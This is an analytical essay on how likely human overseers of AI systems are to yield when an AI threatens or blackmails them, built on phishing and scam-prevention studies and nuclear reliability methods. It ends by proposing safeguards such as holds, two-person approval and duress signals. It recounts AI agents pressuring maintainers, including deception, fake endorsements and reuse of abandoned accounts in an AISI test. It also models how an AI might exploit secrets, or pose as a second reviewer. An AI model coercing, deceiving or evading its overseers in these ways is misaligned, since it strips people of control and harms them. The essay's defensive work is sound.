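Two large randomised experiments suggest that ordinary security training does very little. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees of a healthcare organisation in San Diego. Employees in the training groups, who saw teaching material whenever they clicked, had a failure rate only 1.7 percentage points lower than that of a control group who never saw any. How recently someone had taken the compulsory annual course made no significant difference. However, more than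 half of the sessions with the teaching material ended within ten seconds, so the experiment mainly tested training that people ignored.

In the other experiment, training seems to have backfired. Lain and colleagues (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, report on 14,733 employees of a large company who each received eight mock phishing emails over 15 months. The half whom the company sent to a training page after a mistake clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 times for the other half. Some employees may have taken the page as a sign that the company was protecting them. Short warnings above the emails reduced clicks by 64%, but they appeared only on the simulated emails, so employees could have learned that a warning meant a test. Tóth and colleagues, by contrast, found that regular simulations combined with targeted training halved the rate of successful attacks within six months.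 But Ho and colleagues point out that a rate can also fall because later emails are easier to spot, which is why an untrained control group is important.

The email studies concern people who failed to notice a trick. An overseer who understands a threat has already noticed that something is wrong, and needs help to act on that judgement. Preparing overseers for threats could therefore work better or worse than anti-phishing training, and the email studies don't show which.

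The same hospital data suggest that the sender's choices matter far more than the recipient's training. While 1.8% of recipients fell for a message about an Outlook password, 30.8% fell for one about a vacation policy change. This 29-point difference is about 17 times the effect of training. It reflects the choice of subject more than skilled writing, but an AI system that can read a company's email is well placed to learn which subjects its overseers care about.

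Giving each row of the table a number and multiplying them may not produce a sound estimate. Engineers do something similar to estimate human error in nuclear power plants, but even there the right way to combine the conditions that affect performance is open to question. In the SPAR-H method, the analyst rates those conditions, adjusts a basic error rate for them, allows for dependence between errors and finally applies a minimum value, according to a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC paid the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) to evaluate the technical basis for the formula in a newer method.

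For threats, multiplying the effects of the conditions would certainly give wrong estimates, because the conditions overlap. A shameful secret gives the overseer a reason to consult nobody, and a short deadline leaves no time to consult anyone, so both partly count as isolation. Much of a skilled model's effect would also come from creating the other conditions. If a secret, a deadline and isolation each raised the yield rate by half, multiplication would turn a starting rate of 30% into an impossible 101%. The table is better used to decide whether a case belongs near the top or the bottom of a range.

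### What two refusals can establish

The two best-documented overseers whom AI agents put under pressure, Scott Shambaugh and the maintainer in the AISI incident, both refused. It would be easy to conclude that overseers are hard to frighten. But if the true yield rate is y, the chance that two unconnected people both refuse is (1 − y)². This chance falls to 5% when

y = 1 − √0.05 ≈ 0.78

At 95% confidence, two refusals rule out only yield rates above 78%. If half of all overseers gave in, two refusals in a row would still happen a quarter of the time.

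The bound falls slowly as cases accumulate. It would take 20 refusals with no yields to bring it down to 14%, 29 to get below 10%, and 59 to get below 5%. Researchers who test AI models face the same problem. Lynch and colleagues ran each simulation 20 times per model, and they caution that this is enough to show that a behaviour recurs but not to rank models by how often it does.

The 78% bound also assumes that refusals and yields are equally likely to become public, which is almost certainly false. If refusals are ten times as likely as yields to become public, as in the made-up example of 100 threatened overseers, the bound rises to 97%.

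Counting these as two refused threats is generous. The maintainer in the AISI incident resisted deception and social pressure, not coercion. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was "narrow" and depended on human vigilance. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* describes a human as at least partly behind the attack on Shambaugh, which is more definite than Shambaugh's own estimate. That leaves one possible threat from an AI system, and a single refusal rules out only yield rates above 95%.

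### Repeated attempts

If an overseer has the same chance p of yielding to each of n attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of yielding at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a yield rate of 5% per attempt and 20 attempts, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Phishing studies can test the assumption of independence. Employees in the study by Lain and colleagues clicked on 5.67% of emails. If clicks were independent, 37% of employees would have clicked at least once in eight emails, but 32.1% did. The San Diego employees received roughly seven and a half emails each and clicked on about 12.7% of them on average. Independence would predict that about 64% clicked at least once, but 56% did. Both results are somewhat below the prediction, largely because some people click repeatedly while others hardly ever do.

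Lasting differences between people can have a much larger effect over 20 attempts. Suppose that one overseer in ten yields to 41% of attempts and the other nine yield to 1%, so the average is still 5%. After 20 attempts, the susceptible overseer has almost certainly yielded at least once, but only 18% of the others have. The chance that an overseer picked at random has yielded is therefore 26%, compared with 64% if every overseer yielded to 5% of attempts.

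This protects a single overseer more than it protects an organisation. If any one overseer can approve an action alone, an AI system that makes one attempt on each of 20 randomly chosen overseers again has a 64% chance of success.

Adaptation raises the estimate. The emails in the phishing studies did not change in response to what an employee did, whereas the agent in AISI's test responded to each setback. The Record reports that after a GitHub user exposed the agent's malware, the agent claimed to have included the malicious content by accident, and it arranged more fake endorsements. According to The Decoder, it switched to Danish for a Danish-speaking maintainer, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. A system that learns what works may not need 20 attempts. If it finds an approach with a 30% chance of success, three attempts give it a 66% chance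 of succeeding at least once.

Reporting lowers the estimate more than anything else here. Suppose an overseer who refuses has a 50% chance of reporting the attempt, and a report ends the series because somebody disconnects the system. With a yield rate of 5% per attempt, the chance of ever yielding over 20 attempts falls from 64% to about 10%. If only one refusal in five leads to a report, the chance is about 21%. Shambaugh and the maintainer both worked in public, where others could see the pressure. Nobody else sees a threat sent to an overseer privately, so a series of 20 attempts is more plausible.

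### Two overseers

Requiring two people to approve an action reduces the risk only to the extent that they respond independently. Let each have the same chance p of yielding to a threat, and let r be the correlation between their responses. It is 0 if one person's response gives no information about the other's, and 1 if they always do the same thing. The chance that both yield is

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

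The first term is the chance that both overseers yield if they are independent, and the second is the amount added by whatever they have in common. With p = 0.10, the result is 1% at r = 0 and 3.7% at r = 0.3. Adding a second overseer therefore makes yielding ten times less likely at r = 0, but less than three times less likely at r = 0.3.

Nuclear engineers face the same problem when one operator is supposed to catch another's mistake. The NRC's handbook for an older method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), distinguishes five levels of dependence between human failures. Its equations for the chance of a second failure are equivalent to fixing r at 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. For two overseers who would each yield 10% of the time, they give these results:

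| Dependence | r | Second yields if the first has | Both yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 10% | 1% |
| Low | 0.05 | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | 0.14 | 23% | 2.3% |
| High | 0.5 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

These levels are conventions, not measurements of frightened people. Yang and Park, in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, are among those trying to give them a firmer empirical basis. Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026), in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, call dependence a critical source of uncertainty, particularly when operators must act one after another under growing stress. An r of 0.3 for overseers, between moderate and high dependence, is therefore a guess, but zero would be much harder to defend.

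Several things could make two overseers yield together. The AI system might send both the same threat, or threaten something they share, such as the future of their team. Both might rely on a summary that the system wrote. If the second overseer can see that the first has approved, each may leave the decision to the other. An overseer who has yielded also has a motive to persuade the other to approve, because a refusal would raise questions about the first approval. Two people who report to the same impatient manager are less independent than two from different departments. In the worst case, the second person is a false identity that the AI system controls, and the chance of getting both approvals is p.

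For shutdowns, requiring two overseers to agree raises the risk instead of lowering it, because the system stays on if either of them yields. With p = 0.10, that happens 19% of the time at r = 0 and 16.3% at r = 0.3, compared with 10% for a single overseer. If each can shut the system down alone, it stays on only when both yield, and the table above applies.

### Illustrative ranges

The ranges below are judgements of how often an overseer would yield to a single serious threat, which may include several messages. A "prepared" overseer knows that an AI system might make threats, has practised a response and knows whom to tell. The team consists of two prepared overseers who must both approve an action.

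| Overseer | Threat is a bluff or concerns a minor penalty | Threat to reveal a real, damaging secret |
|---|---|---|
| Alone and unprepared | 15–50% | 30–80% |
| Alone and prepared | 5–25% | 15–60% |
| Team with safeguards | 2–12% | 3–20% |

The 15–50% range comes directly from the reference classes. For the prepared overseer, the lower end assumes that preparation reduces yielding by two-thirds, about as much as warnings did in the study by Lain and colleagues. The upper end assumes that it reduces yielding by half, as Tóth and colleagues found. Both assumptions are optimistic, because the training in San Diego achieved far less. An overseer whose only preparation is a yearly online course belongs in the first row.

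The team's figures come from the formula for two people with r = 0.3. Those in the right-hand column are for a team in which the AI system has a secret about only one member, so the other yields at the ordinary rate for a prepared overseer. None of the team's figures include any benefit from a hold or a duress signal, which could lower them further.

The right-hand column is more speculative. It rests mainly on ransomware data, where the share of Coveware's cases that ended in payment fell from 85% to 23%. Ransomware victims can restore data from backups, but a person has no similar way to recover a marriage or a reputation, so the range for a lone, unprepared overseer extends close to 85%.

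### The case for lower figures

There are three arguments that these ranges are too high. First, ordinary employees resist most attempts to deceive them. In the study by Lain and colleagues, 4.1% of the phishing emails led to a dangerous action such as entering a password, and about nine in ten reported attempts to trick businesses with a fake executive or a fake invoice failed. Second, overseers know that they are dealing with a machine, and people worked much less hard for a robot supervisor than for a human one. Third, a threat is easy to notice, while a phishing email works only if the target doesn't recognise it.

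Some of this is persuasive. A prepared overseer who receives an obvious bluff might well yield only 2% of the time, and a team of two would then yield about 0.6% of the time. But the email figure is a share of all the employees targeted, and the company did not record who opened the messages. If only about a third did, as in the university study by Hydari and colleagues, the rate among readers was closer to 12%. Half of the nurses who obeyed in Hofling's study had recognised the problem, so recognising it does not guarantee a refusal either. The robot supervisor had no hold over anyone, so low regard for machines may not help an overseer who believes the AI can email their family.

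### The case for higher figures

Most of the reference classes involve weak threats from people who knew little about their targets. An AI system at work may have a great deal of information about its target. Even without a threat or private information, the vacation email fooled 30.8% of San Diego employees. Models are also still improving, and people are not obviously becoming harder to frighten. Shambaugh asks how many people would send $10,000 to a stranger who knew intimate details of their lives and threatened to expose an affair. He also suspects that a false accusation might be enough if it came with a fabricated picture. If he is right, the table's two columns will become harder to distinguish, because a bluff that other people would believe can do as much damage as a real secret.

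This argument supports the upper end of the right-hand column more than it supports a general increase. Greater skill at persuasion can make a threat more credible, but an overseer who can check the claim with one phone call can resist without having to out-argue the system.

### Which assumption matters most

For a single threat, the result depends most on whether the AI system holds a real secret. If two prepared overseers would each yield 10% of the time, and the correlation between them is r = 0.3, both yield 3.7% of the time. Training as effective as that in San Diego would reduce this to about 3%. With the individual rate still at 10%, the chance that both yield is 1% at r = 0 and 5.5% at r = 0.5. But if the system has a damaging secret about each overseer that raises their individual rates to 40%, the chance that both yield is 23% at r = 0.3.

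Over a longer period, the number of unreported threats can matter even more. If the original team faced twenty independent threats, each with a 3.7% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 53%. Realistic drills could replace some of these guesses with measurements, although no employer could ethically run one that threatened to expose a real secret. The largest uncertainty is therefore the hardest to reduce by experiment, and an organisation can do more about it by limiting what its AI systems can learn about their overseers.

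## Trials of measures against scams

A three-minute lesson can make people much warier of fraudulent offers, but in the best-known trial the effect had disappeared six months later. The estimates for prepared overseers are based on the assumption that preparation reduces yielding by half to two-thirds. Few measures against scams have achieved a reduction that large, and even fewer have sustained it.

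### Lessons, warnings and practice

Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021), in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, randomly assigned American adults to watch a short video about investment fraud, to read the same information, or to receive neither. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 10, how likely they would be to accept two fraudulent investment offers. The average rating was 5.4 without a lesson, 3.2 after the video and 3.0 after the text. Interest in a genuine investment fell much less, from 5.1 without a lesson to 4.8 after the video and 4.5 after the text, so the lesson did more to help people spot fraud than to make them wary of all investments.

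Six months later, people who had received a single lesson rated fraudulent offers at 5.6 or 5.7, compared with 5.8 for untrained people, a difference that chance could explain. The half of the trained people who had also received a reminder after three months averaged 5.2, so the reminder preserved about a quarter of the original effect. Nearly all of this benefit went to people who scored higher on tests of cognitive ability and financial literacy. The text alone seems to have backfired among the third with the lowest cognitive scores, who six months later thought a loss less likely than untrained people did.

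This is a careful experiment, but it provides little evidence about fear because participants risked no money, nobody hurried them, and the offers promised a profit instead of threatening a penalty.

Trials with past victims used more realistic scams. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024) describes a 2003 trial by AARP, a US organisation for people aged 50 and over. Volunteers telephoned 119 people whose names were on call lists that the FBI had seized from fraudsters. They warned some of them about telemarketing fraud and asked the others about television. Within five days, a caller tried a fraudulent sales pitch on them, and those who had been warned were less susceptible. The FTC's *A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research* (2024) reports that, in AARP's work, people who had made their own plan for getting off a sales call resisted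 better. Telling people to picture a man in a black ski mask asking for money did not help, so frightening people about scammers may be a poor way to prepare them for intimidation.

In a larger trial, published in 2014, volunteers warned past victims about either the scam they would later face or a different one. Two or four weeks later, a caller offered to help them apply for a government grant in return for a $279 fee. The Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* reports that both warnings made people less likely to accept without hesitation. The warning about the same scam produced more outright refusals, but it worked at two weeks and no longer at four, while the warning about a different scam still worked at four. This odd result is weak evidence, because splitting the sample by warning and delay left fairly small groups.

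Langton, DeLiema and colleagues (2026), in *Calling All Fraud Fighters!*, provide stronger evidence because they observed responses to real scams. They worked with the US Postal Inspection Service and randomly chose which past victims of mail fraud would receive warnings by post. Over the next four months, the share who responded to another mail scam was five percentage points lower among those who got the warnings (p = .029). However, a scam letter gives its target time to think, which a threatening caller does not.

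Practice may protect people for longer than information does. *Building Critical Capabilities to Combat Digital Financial Fraud* (Bird and Mazer, 2026) tested an audio game with mobile money users in Uganda. Players followed a couple through several scams, made choices under time pressure and heard what happened next. The game taught them to pause, check through a trusted channel, and then refuse or report. Six to nine months later, players were losing 20% less money to fraud than people who had not played.

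Text messages with the same advice had no effect on people without this training. Among those who had played the game, the messages raised the share who complained to the regulator by 0.36 percentage points from a base of 0.7%, an increase of about half. This matters because reporting can end a series of attempts. The people who ran the project wrote the brief, and its text gives no margin of error for the 20%.

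Mass warnings have a poor record. Jensen and colleagues studied a message that a Danish bank sent to customers over 40 in September 2020 and found no significant effect on fraud, though with only 247 victims in the data, they could have missed a modest benefit. An anti-fraud expert at the bank also said it was odd for a bank to tell customers not to trust callers who say they are from a bank. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Can providing information to consumers about scams mitigate victimization?* reports that in a survey experiment in Kenya, tips on spotting scams made people more confident in their judgement but no better at telling scams from genuine messages. This added confidence could be harmful if it makes people less likely to ask for a second opinion.

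| Measure | People | Result | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lesson (Burke and colleagues) | 1,976 adults | Interest in fraudulent offers about 40% lower | Immediately |
| One lesson, no reminder (Burke and colleagues) | 1,780 adults in the whole follow-up | No measurable effect | After six months |
| Lesson and reminder (Burke and colleagues) | Same follow-up | Interest 9.5% lower | After six months |
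| Telephone warning (Stanford Center on Longevity) | 895 past victims | Fewer accepted a mock offer without hesitation | After two or four weeks |
| Posted warnings (Langton and colleagues) | 2,253 past victims | Five points fewer cheated again | Over four months |
| Practice game (Bird and Mazer) | 27,162 mobile money users | 20% less money lost | After six to nine months |
| Mass message (Jensen and colleagues) | 1,447 bank customers | No significant effect | Over six months |

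All of these except the last were randomised trials. No meta-analysis from 2024 to 2026 appears to have combined them, and their outcomes differ so much that an average would mean little. The FTC's review summarises studies without pooling their results. It found few direct tests of scam warnings, so it also drew on research into health messages.

### Why phishing training does so little

Ho and colleagues also looked into why training lowered failure rates by only 1.7 percentage points at UC San Diego Health. They randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, with roughly 3,950 people in each group.

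Part of the explanation is that employees saw the training only if they clicked on a simulated phishing email. About 10% clicked on a typical email, so the other 90% got no training in that round. Many of them needed it too, since hundreds who had avoided seven emails clicked on the eighth. Employees who reached the training closed the page immediately in 37% to 51% of sessions, depending on the format, and completed only 24% of sessions overall. They completed their first session no more often than later ones, so they were not simply tired of the training.

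Employees who had completed an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fail a later test than those who had received one but not finished it. Employees who finished a static page of advice did no better than those who didn't, and their odds of failing rose with each additional page they completed. The 19% difference could partly arise because people who finish exercises are less likely to fail anyway, but then one would expect people who finished the static pages to do better too.

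Trained employees as a whole were 9.5% less likely to fail than the control group. The exercise explains only part of that difference, even if it really does reduce failures by 19%. Employees completed less than a quarter of the interactive sessions, so the exercise would reduce failures across the groups assigned to it by roughly 5% at most. Some of the remaining difference probably came from trained employees learning that they had fallen for a test, because people in the control group saw only an error page.

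This fits *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain and Jost, 2024), which found that such training works by periodically reminding employees of the threat, not through its content, which they rarely read. As Ho and colleagues describe that study, people who received training did no better than those who only got an email warning of consequences if they failed again. An organisation might therefore get most of the benefit from a short reminder alone.

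Proofpoint, which sells such training and whose platform delivered it in San Diego, conceded in reply that learning science makes the outcomes "not only unsurprising but also predictable". Its reply suggests that better-designed training could do more. Tóth and colleagues reported that the rate of successful attacks roughly halved, from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter, but this is weak evidence for better design because they had no untrained control group. The lowest rate, 2.8%, came in August, when many employees were on holiday and ignoring their email.

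Teaching people how to pay attention may protect them from scams better than teaching them rules for recognising scams. Hydari and colleagues summarise a 2017 experiment with 355 university students and staff, some of whom learned rules for recognising phishing while others learned mindfulness techniques. Ten days later, the mindfulness group was less susceptible to a fake request for their passwords than the rules group or an untrained group. Like the game in Uganda, the mindfulness training taught a habit that applies to many kinds of message, but ten days is too short to show that the habit lasts.

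### Bank staff who step in

A bank employee can stop a payment even if the customer has forgotten every warning. The best-known training for this is BankSafe, an online course from AARP. In a six-month pilot with 1,816 employees of 82 banks and credit unions, trained staff stopped $900,915 from leaving customers' accounts, compared with $54,384 for untrained staff, according to AARP's *Incidence of Financial Exploitation Greatly Declines with BankSafe Training* (2019). McKnight's Senior Living reports savings of $865 per trained employee and $70 per untrained one.

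This twelvefold difference may depend heavily on one customer. Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works* lists a single case of $500,000 among the results. If the total includes it, removing it would leave about $385 per trained employee, or five to six times the figure for untrained staff. That would still be a large difference, but some of it would not be due to the training if keener employees or busier branches were more likely to receive it.

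A count of cases is less sensitive to one large loss. Virginia Tech's *AARP BankSafe Research Report* found that trained staff reported suspected exploitation at four times the rate of untrained staff. Some of those suspicions may have been wrong, and the reports covered every kind of financial exploitation, including by relatives. Training probably makes staff more willing to step in, but the pilot does not show how often they can talk a customer out of obeying a threat. AARP also had an interest in the result, and the programme's director co-wrote the evaluation.

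Agencies' own totals are much weaker evidence. AARP now estimates that BankSafe has saved $400 million, but the estimate has no comparison group. Singapore Police Force's *Anti-Scam Centre And Five Banks Collaborate To Foil Over 600 Scam Attempts* (2026) credits a two-month operation with averting more than S$38 million in potential losses, or roughly S$60,000 per attempt. Some of those customers might have changed their minds without help, and others may have paid later in another way.

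The UK's Banking Protocol has the same problem. It lets branch staff who suspect a scam call the police to speak to the customer. The industry reports the scheme's results as money saved, and there appears to be no controlled trial of it. Sending an officer makes sense when a scammer has told a customer to trust nobody at the bank, but it is unclear how many of these customers a well-trained cashier could have persuaded alone.

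### Delays and restriction orders

Since October 2024, UK payment firms have been able to hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Previously they generally had to complete payments by the end of the next business day. No published study seems to have isolated the effect of this power, so the nearest evidence comes from an online experiment with a mock banking app.

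In *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era*, Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023) asked people in the UK to deal with three payment requests, one of them fraudulent. They had an incentive to pay the genuine requests and avoid the fraud, and 8,958 finished all three tasks. With an ordinary app, 22% made the fraudulent payment. Prominent buttons for cancelling or postponing a payment reduced this to about 10%, and adding warnings that appeared mainly on suspicious payments reduced it to 4%. But this last version also reduced the share of genuine payments that people completed from 57% to 50%.

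One of the frauds was a fake demand for overdue tax. Messages about how much money people could lose had no effect on this fraud, although they helped somewhat with a fake laptop sale. Akesson and colleagues suggest that fear of legal consequences mattered more to people than the possible loss. The buttons and targeted warnings still cut payments of the fake tax from 17% to about 3%. This suggests that giving people an easy way out can help even when warning them about the possible loss does not.

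Participants were under much less pressure than the victims of a real threat scam. They had been told that some payments might not be legitimate, no caller was pressing them, and they had no reason to fear arrest. The buttons also offered several ways out of a payment at once, so the experiment cannot show how much a delay alone would help. Participants chose whether to use the buttons, whereas a bank can impose a hold even on a customer who would never press "cancel".

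Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, in force since 1 July 2025, is stricter. It lets police restrict the accounts of people who insist they are not being scammed despite evidence that they are. The police consider whether the person has already sent the scammer money and is still in contact, according to The Star's *Police can freeze bank accounts for scam protection* (2025). An order can block transfers, cash machine use and credit. It lasts 30 days, and the police can renew it up to five times, according to The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams*.

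The police had issued only 12 orders by 15 February 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). They had lifted one because the person no longer seemed at risk, and nine were still in force. The other two ended because they had reached the limit of five extensions, not because the police had decided that the danger was over. An order can evidently stop someone from paying for six months without settling whether they will pay afterwards. The ministry did not report how much money the orders saved or whether anyone sent money once an order ended.

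National figures cannot show whether the orders reduced scams. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* reports that scam cases fell by 14.4% and losses by 17.9% in the first half of the year. But VietnamPlus' *Singapore enacts law allowing bank account freezes to prevent scams* puts the number of cases in 2024 at 51,501, and a dozen orders can hardly have changed a national trend of that size. The police credit a range of measures, including directives to Apple, Google and Meta.

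One objection is that adults are entitled to make bad decisions with their own money. The Star's *Tough love to protect scam victims* (2024) called the plans intrusive, and an order does take control of someone's everyday finances because the police disagree with their judgement. Ten of the 12 people had to ask the police for money for daily expenses, and the police approved these requests. But the ministry has decided not to prioritise partial restrictions, such as a limit on transfers, because banks would need to make major changes to their systems.

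Supporters can answer that a person acting on a scammer's lies is not making a free choice, and that a delay is easier to undo than a loss. I find this convincing for a hold of a few days, which gives time to check the story, but less so after several months, when the person has heard the evidence and still wants to pay. The objection is also weaker at work, where an overseer's power to approve belongs to the organisation.

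### When the target is already frightened

Most lessons and warnings help only if the target remembers them during the scam. The FTC's review cites experimental evidence that strong emotion makes it harder to recall and consider earlier warnings, and other research in which people under stress were less likely to heed warnings. *Effective forewarning requires central route processing*, a Japanese study of scam prevention, argues that a warning helps only if people can think carefully about what they are hearing, which a frightened person with five minutes to decide often cannot do.

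Showing people a warning at the right moment does not reliably stop them from falling for scams. In one small study described by the FTC, researchers gave people a holder for their identity card with a scam warning inside it. More than half still complied with a staged technical support call that asked for a number from the back of that card. In interviews, people who had paid scammers with gift cards said they had seen the warning signs in the shop, but the scammers had coached them beforehand to ignore the signs.

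Training is therefore best seen as a measure that works before someone is frightened, if it works at all. A practised routine may hold up better than a remembered fact, since the players in Uganda rehearsed under time pressure, but they were choosing for fictional characters and had nothing to fear themselves. Once someone is frightened, measures that do not rely on their judgement are more promising, such as a trained third person or a compulsory hold. These have limits too, because a customer can lie to a cashier, and someone in Ruchika Tandon's position would spend the hold alone with the scammers.

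Unfortunately, these measures also have the weakest evidence. The randomised trials tested lessons, warnings and an app, and none exposed people to a serious personal threat or a threat to reveal a secret. A person threatened with exposure of a secret may want to keep even a helpful third person out. Akesson and colleagues estimate that a trial in a live payments app might need many millions of payments because fraud is very rare. A bank could manage with far fewer if it studied only payments it already considered suspicious. It could hold all of them and randomly choose which customers also got a call from a trained employee during the wait. This would show whether the wait alone is enough to free a frightened person or whether somebody has to talk to them.

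## Rules for oversight teams based on scam prevention

Lessons and warnings often fail once a person is frightened, so an oversight team should rely mainly on arrangements that still work if a member panics. The protocol below covers what to do before, during and after a threat. In the last column, "moderate" means experiments or field results from a related setting, and "weak" means case reports, surveys or reasoning. No rule is graded above "moderate" because nobody appears to have tested any of them against a threat from an AI system.

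| Stage | Rule | Pressure it counters | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Nobody can lift a restriction on the system alone | Intimidation, perceived expertise | Weak: long military practice |
| Before | One person can stop the system at once; loosening control takes two people and a hold | Time pressure | Moderate: pharmacy robberies, a mock banking app |
| Before | The system sees as little as possible of staff's personal data | Shame | Weak: simulated blackmail that relied on private emails |
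| Before | Managers promise not to punish anyone for reporting a threat or an embarrassing secret | Shame | Weak: accounts by scam victims |
| During | The overseer stops replying and gives no reasons | Intimidation | Moderate: obedience experiments |
| During | A colleague takes over | Imposed isolation | Moderate: obedience experiments, case reports |
| During | The colleague checks the system's claims through a separate channel | Perceived expertise, time pressure | Weak: case reports |
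| During | The overseer can send a duress signal | Imposed isolation | Weak: use in burglar alarms |
| After | Uninvolved colleagues review decisions made under threat and reverse them where possible | Shame, which repeated demands exploit | Weak: reasoning |
| After | The employer supports the overseer and helps with any disclosure | Shame | Weak: accounts by scam victims |

Oversight teams need different rules for stopping an AI system and for loosening its restrictions. An unnecessary shutdown usually wastes some hours of work, but an organisation may never be able to take back access it should not have given.

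The estimates for a single threat depended most on whether the system holds a real secret, which the rule on personal data addresses. An organisation can keep the system out of personnel files and staff mailboxes, and report decisions to it under a team name so it does not learn who its reviewers are. If a company wants AI to handle staff email, it could use a separate system that never needs approval from the employees whose email it handles.

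An overseer who is threatened should close the window and phone the colleague on duty, using a number from a printed list, rather than try to win the argument. Refusing is easier without a confrontation, and current models argue better than people do. These steps are also easier to practise than clever replies.

The later review should include the overseer's earlier approvals, because the first threat anyone reports may not be the first one they received.

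### Safes that nobody can open quickly

The best field evidence for a hold comes from pharmacies that keep narcotics in time-lock safes. *Holdup Delay Locks* (Dunckel, 1988) describes locks that make the user wait four to 30 minutes, usually 15, after dialling the combination. CVS, an American pharmacy chain, told CBS News that it fitted such safes in 158 stores around Indianapolis in 2015 and that pharmacy robberies there fell by 70% within a year. The Alberta College of Pharmacy reports a 94% fall in British Columbia, which introduced similar standards the same year.

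These figures come from a company and a regulator that favour the safes, and neither gives a comparison group. CVS started in Indianapolis because the city had many robberies, and a better year tends to follow an unusually bad one anyway. Blue Line's *Time delayed safes for securing narcotics now fully implemented* (2024) reports that Toronto pharmacies had suffered 10 robberies by one point in 2024, compared with 60 by the same point in 2023. But the sharp decline had begun in 2023, and Ontario did not make the safes compulsory until March 2024. The safes probably work, but they may account for only part of these declines.

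Time-delay safes depend on two conditions that an oversight team can copy: nobody on the premises can shorten the wait, and robbers know this before they come in. Ontario's rule sets a minimum delay of five minutes and forbids override codes and keys, as Halton Regional Police Service's *Robbery Risk Assessment and Prevention* explains. CVS Health's *Preventing pharmacy diversion with time delay safes* says that every store with a safe displays prominent signs. The signs need to be backed by a real lock, since POP Center's *Robbery of Pharmacies*, a guide for police, notes that signs alone have had little effect on other crimes.

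One known danger is that a robber might turn violent instead of leaving. CBS News asked CVS about this, but the company's spokesperson did not answer directly. A pharmacist interviewed by the Alberta College of Pharmacy had worried that armed robbers would wait for the safe to open, and his pharmacy also hired a security guard.

A hold deters an AI system less than it deters a robber, whose risk of arrest rises with every minute of waiting. An AI system doesn't need to escape, so the hold is useful only if somebody uses the time to check the request. It should therefore last until a rested colleague has looked at the request, which for a night shift means well into the next working day.

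### Two keys

The US Air Force requires at least two people at many stages of work with nuclear weapons, so that no "lone individual" can make a mistake or carry out an unauthorised procedure. In missile silos, the crew must turn two keys placed too far apart for one person to reach in time, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*.

War on the Rocks describes the "always/never" dilemma of nuclear command, in which a state wants to be certain that its forces will carry out any lawful launch order and that nobody can launch without authority. A two-person rule helps prevent unauthorised launches, but it also lets one person block a lawful launch. AI oversight can avoid part of this dilemma because stopping a system and giving it more power are separate actions, and only giving it more power needs two people.

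A second-reviewer rule aimed at lone individuals offers little protection when pressure affects both reviewers, or when the second reviewer is really the AI system, as in the AISI incident. A team can reduce these risks by confirming identities through a channel the system cannot use and choosing the second reviewer at random after the request arrives. Each reviewer should see the whole request, but not the other reviewer's answer.

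### Duress codes

Some burglar alarms accept two codes. One switches the alarm off. The other, perhaps the same digits with the last two swapped, appears to do so but silently calls for help. Clark and Hengartner's *Panic Passwords* analyses when such schemes fail, assuming the attacker knows how they work but not which code is which.

A panic code works fairly well for the burglar alarm. An intruder could demand both codes and pick one at random, but would still trigger the alarm half the time. A cash machine that issued marked banknotes in response to a panic code would be much weaker, because a robber could make the victim withdraw money twice, using a different code each time, and get unmarked notes from one of the withdrawals. Locking the account after two different codes helps only if the robber has to leave soon, and does not stop an employer or partner who can keep up the pressure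 for weeks.

Giving people more panic codes creates other problems. If every word except the real password counts as a panic code, a coercer can never make someone run out of them, but anyone who mistypes the password raises a false alarm without knowing it.

An AI system could be as persistent as that employer, so an overseer's signal should work like the burglar alarm. The signal needs to get through only once, and the overseer can't recall it later, even if the system demands it. It should bring in a colleague without changing anything the system can observe. The team should agree on the signal in person and keep it out of chat logs and documents, where the system might find it.

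*The password you hope you never use* surveyed 281 people, who saw a use for duress passwords in critical institutions and in banking. Their opinions do not show whether a frightened person would remember the password. Overseers should practise using it, and an ordinary phone call should work equally well for anyone who forgets it.

### Votes that nobody can prove

In 2005 Ari Juels, Dario Catalano and Markus Jakobsson proposed an online voting scheme that prevents a coercer from checking whether a voter obeyed, even if the voter wants to prove it. *TRIP* (2022) explains that each voter has a real credential and can also use fake ones. A vote cast with a fake credential looks genuine, but a verifiable and anonymous process removes it before the count.

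Researchers have found several weaknesses in this scheme. Counting work grows with the square of the number of ballots, so ten times as many ballots take about a hundred times as much work. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026) reports that a later system, Athena, avoids this problem. It also reports that the original definition of coercion resistance seems to need correcting before any system can satisfy it. In *Is the JCJ voting system really coercion-resistant?*, Cortier, Gaudry and Yang (2024) identify a flaw in the step that removes ballots before the count. This flaw may leak information to coercers.

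Coercion can also begin too early for the scheme to help. *An Epistemic Approach to Coercion-Resistance for Electronic Voting Protocols* (2009) examines Civitas, a system based on the same design. If a coercer forbids someone to register and dishonest officials reveal who has registered, that person cannot safely obtain a credential. An AI system that threatens an overseer before the team has set up its signals and rules would have a similar advantage.

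Ordinary users may also struggle with fake credentials. *E-Vote Your Conscience* (2024), which tested a prototype with 150 people in a Boston park, raises the concern that voters might confuse real and fake credentials or be unable to make a fake one under coercion. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) calls such approaches "a partial solution at best", largely for this reason.

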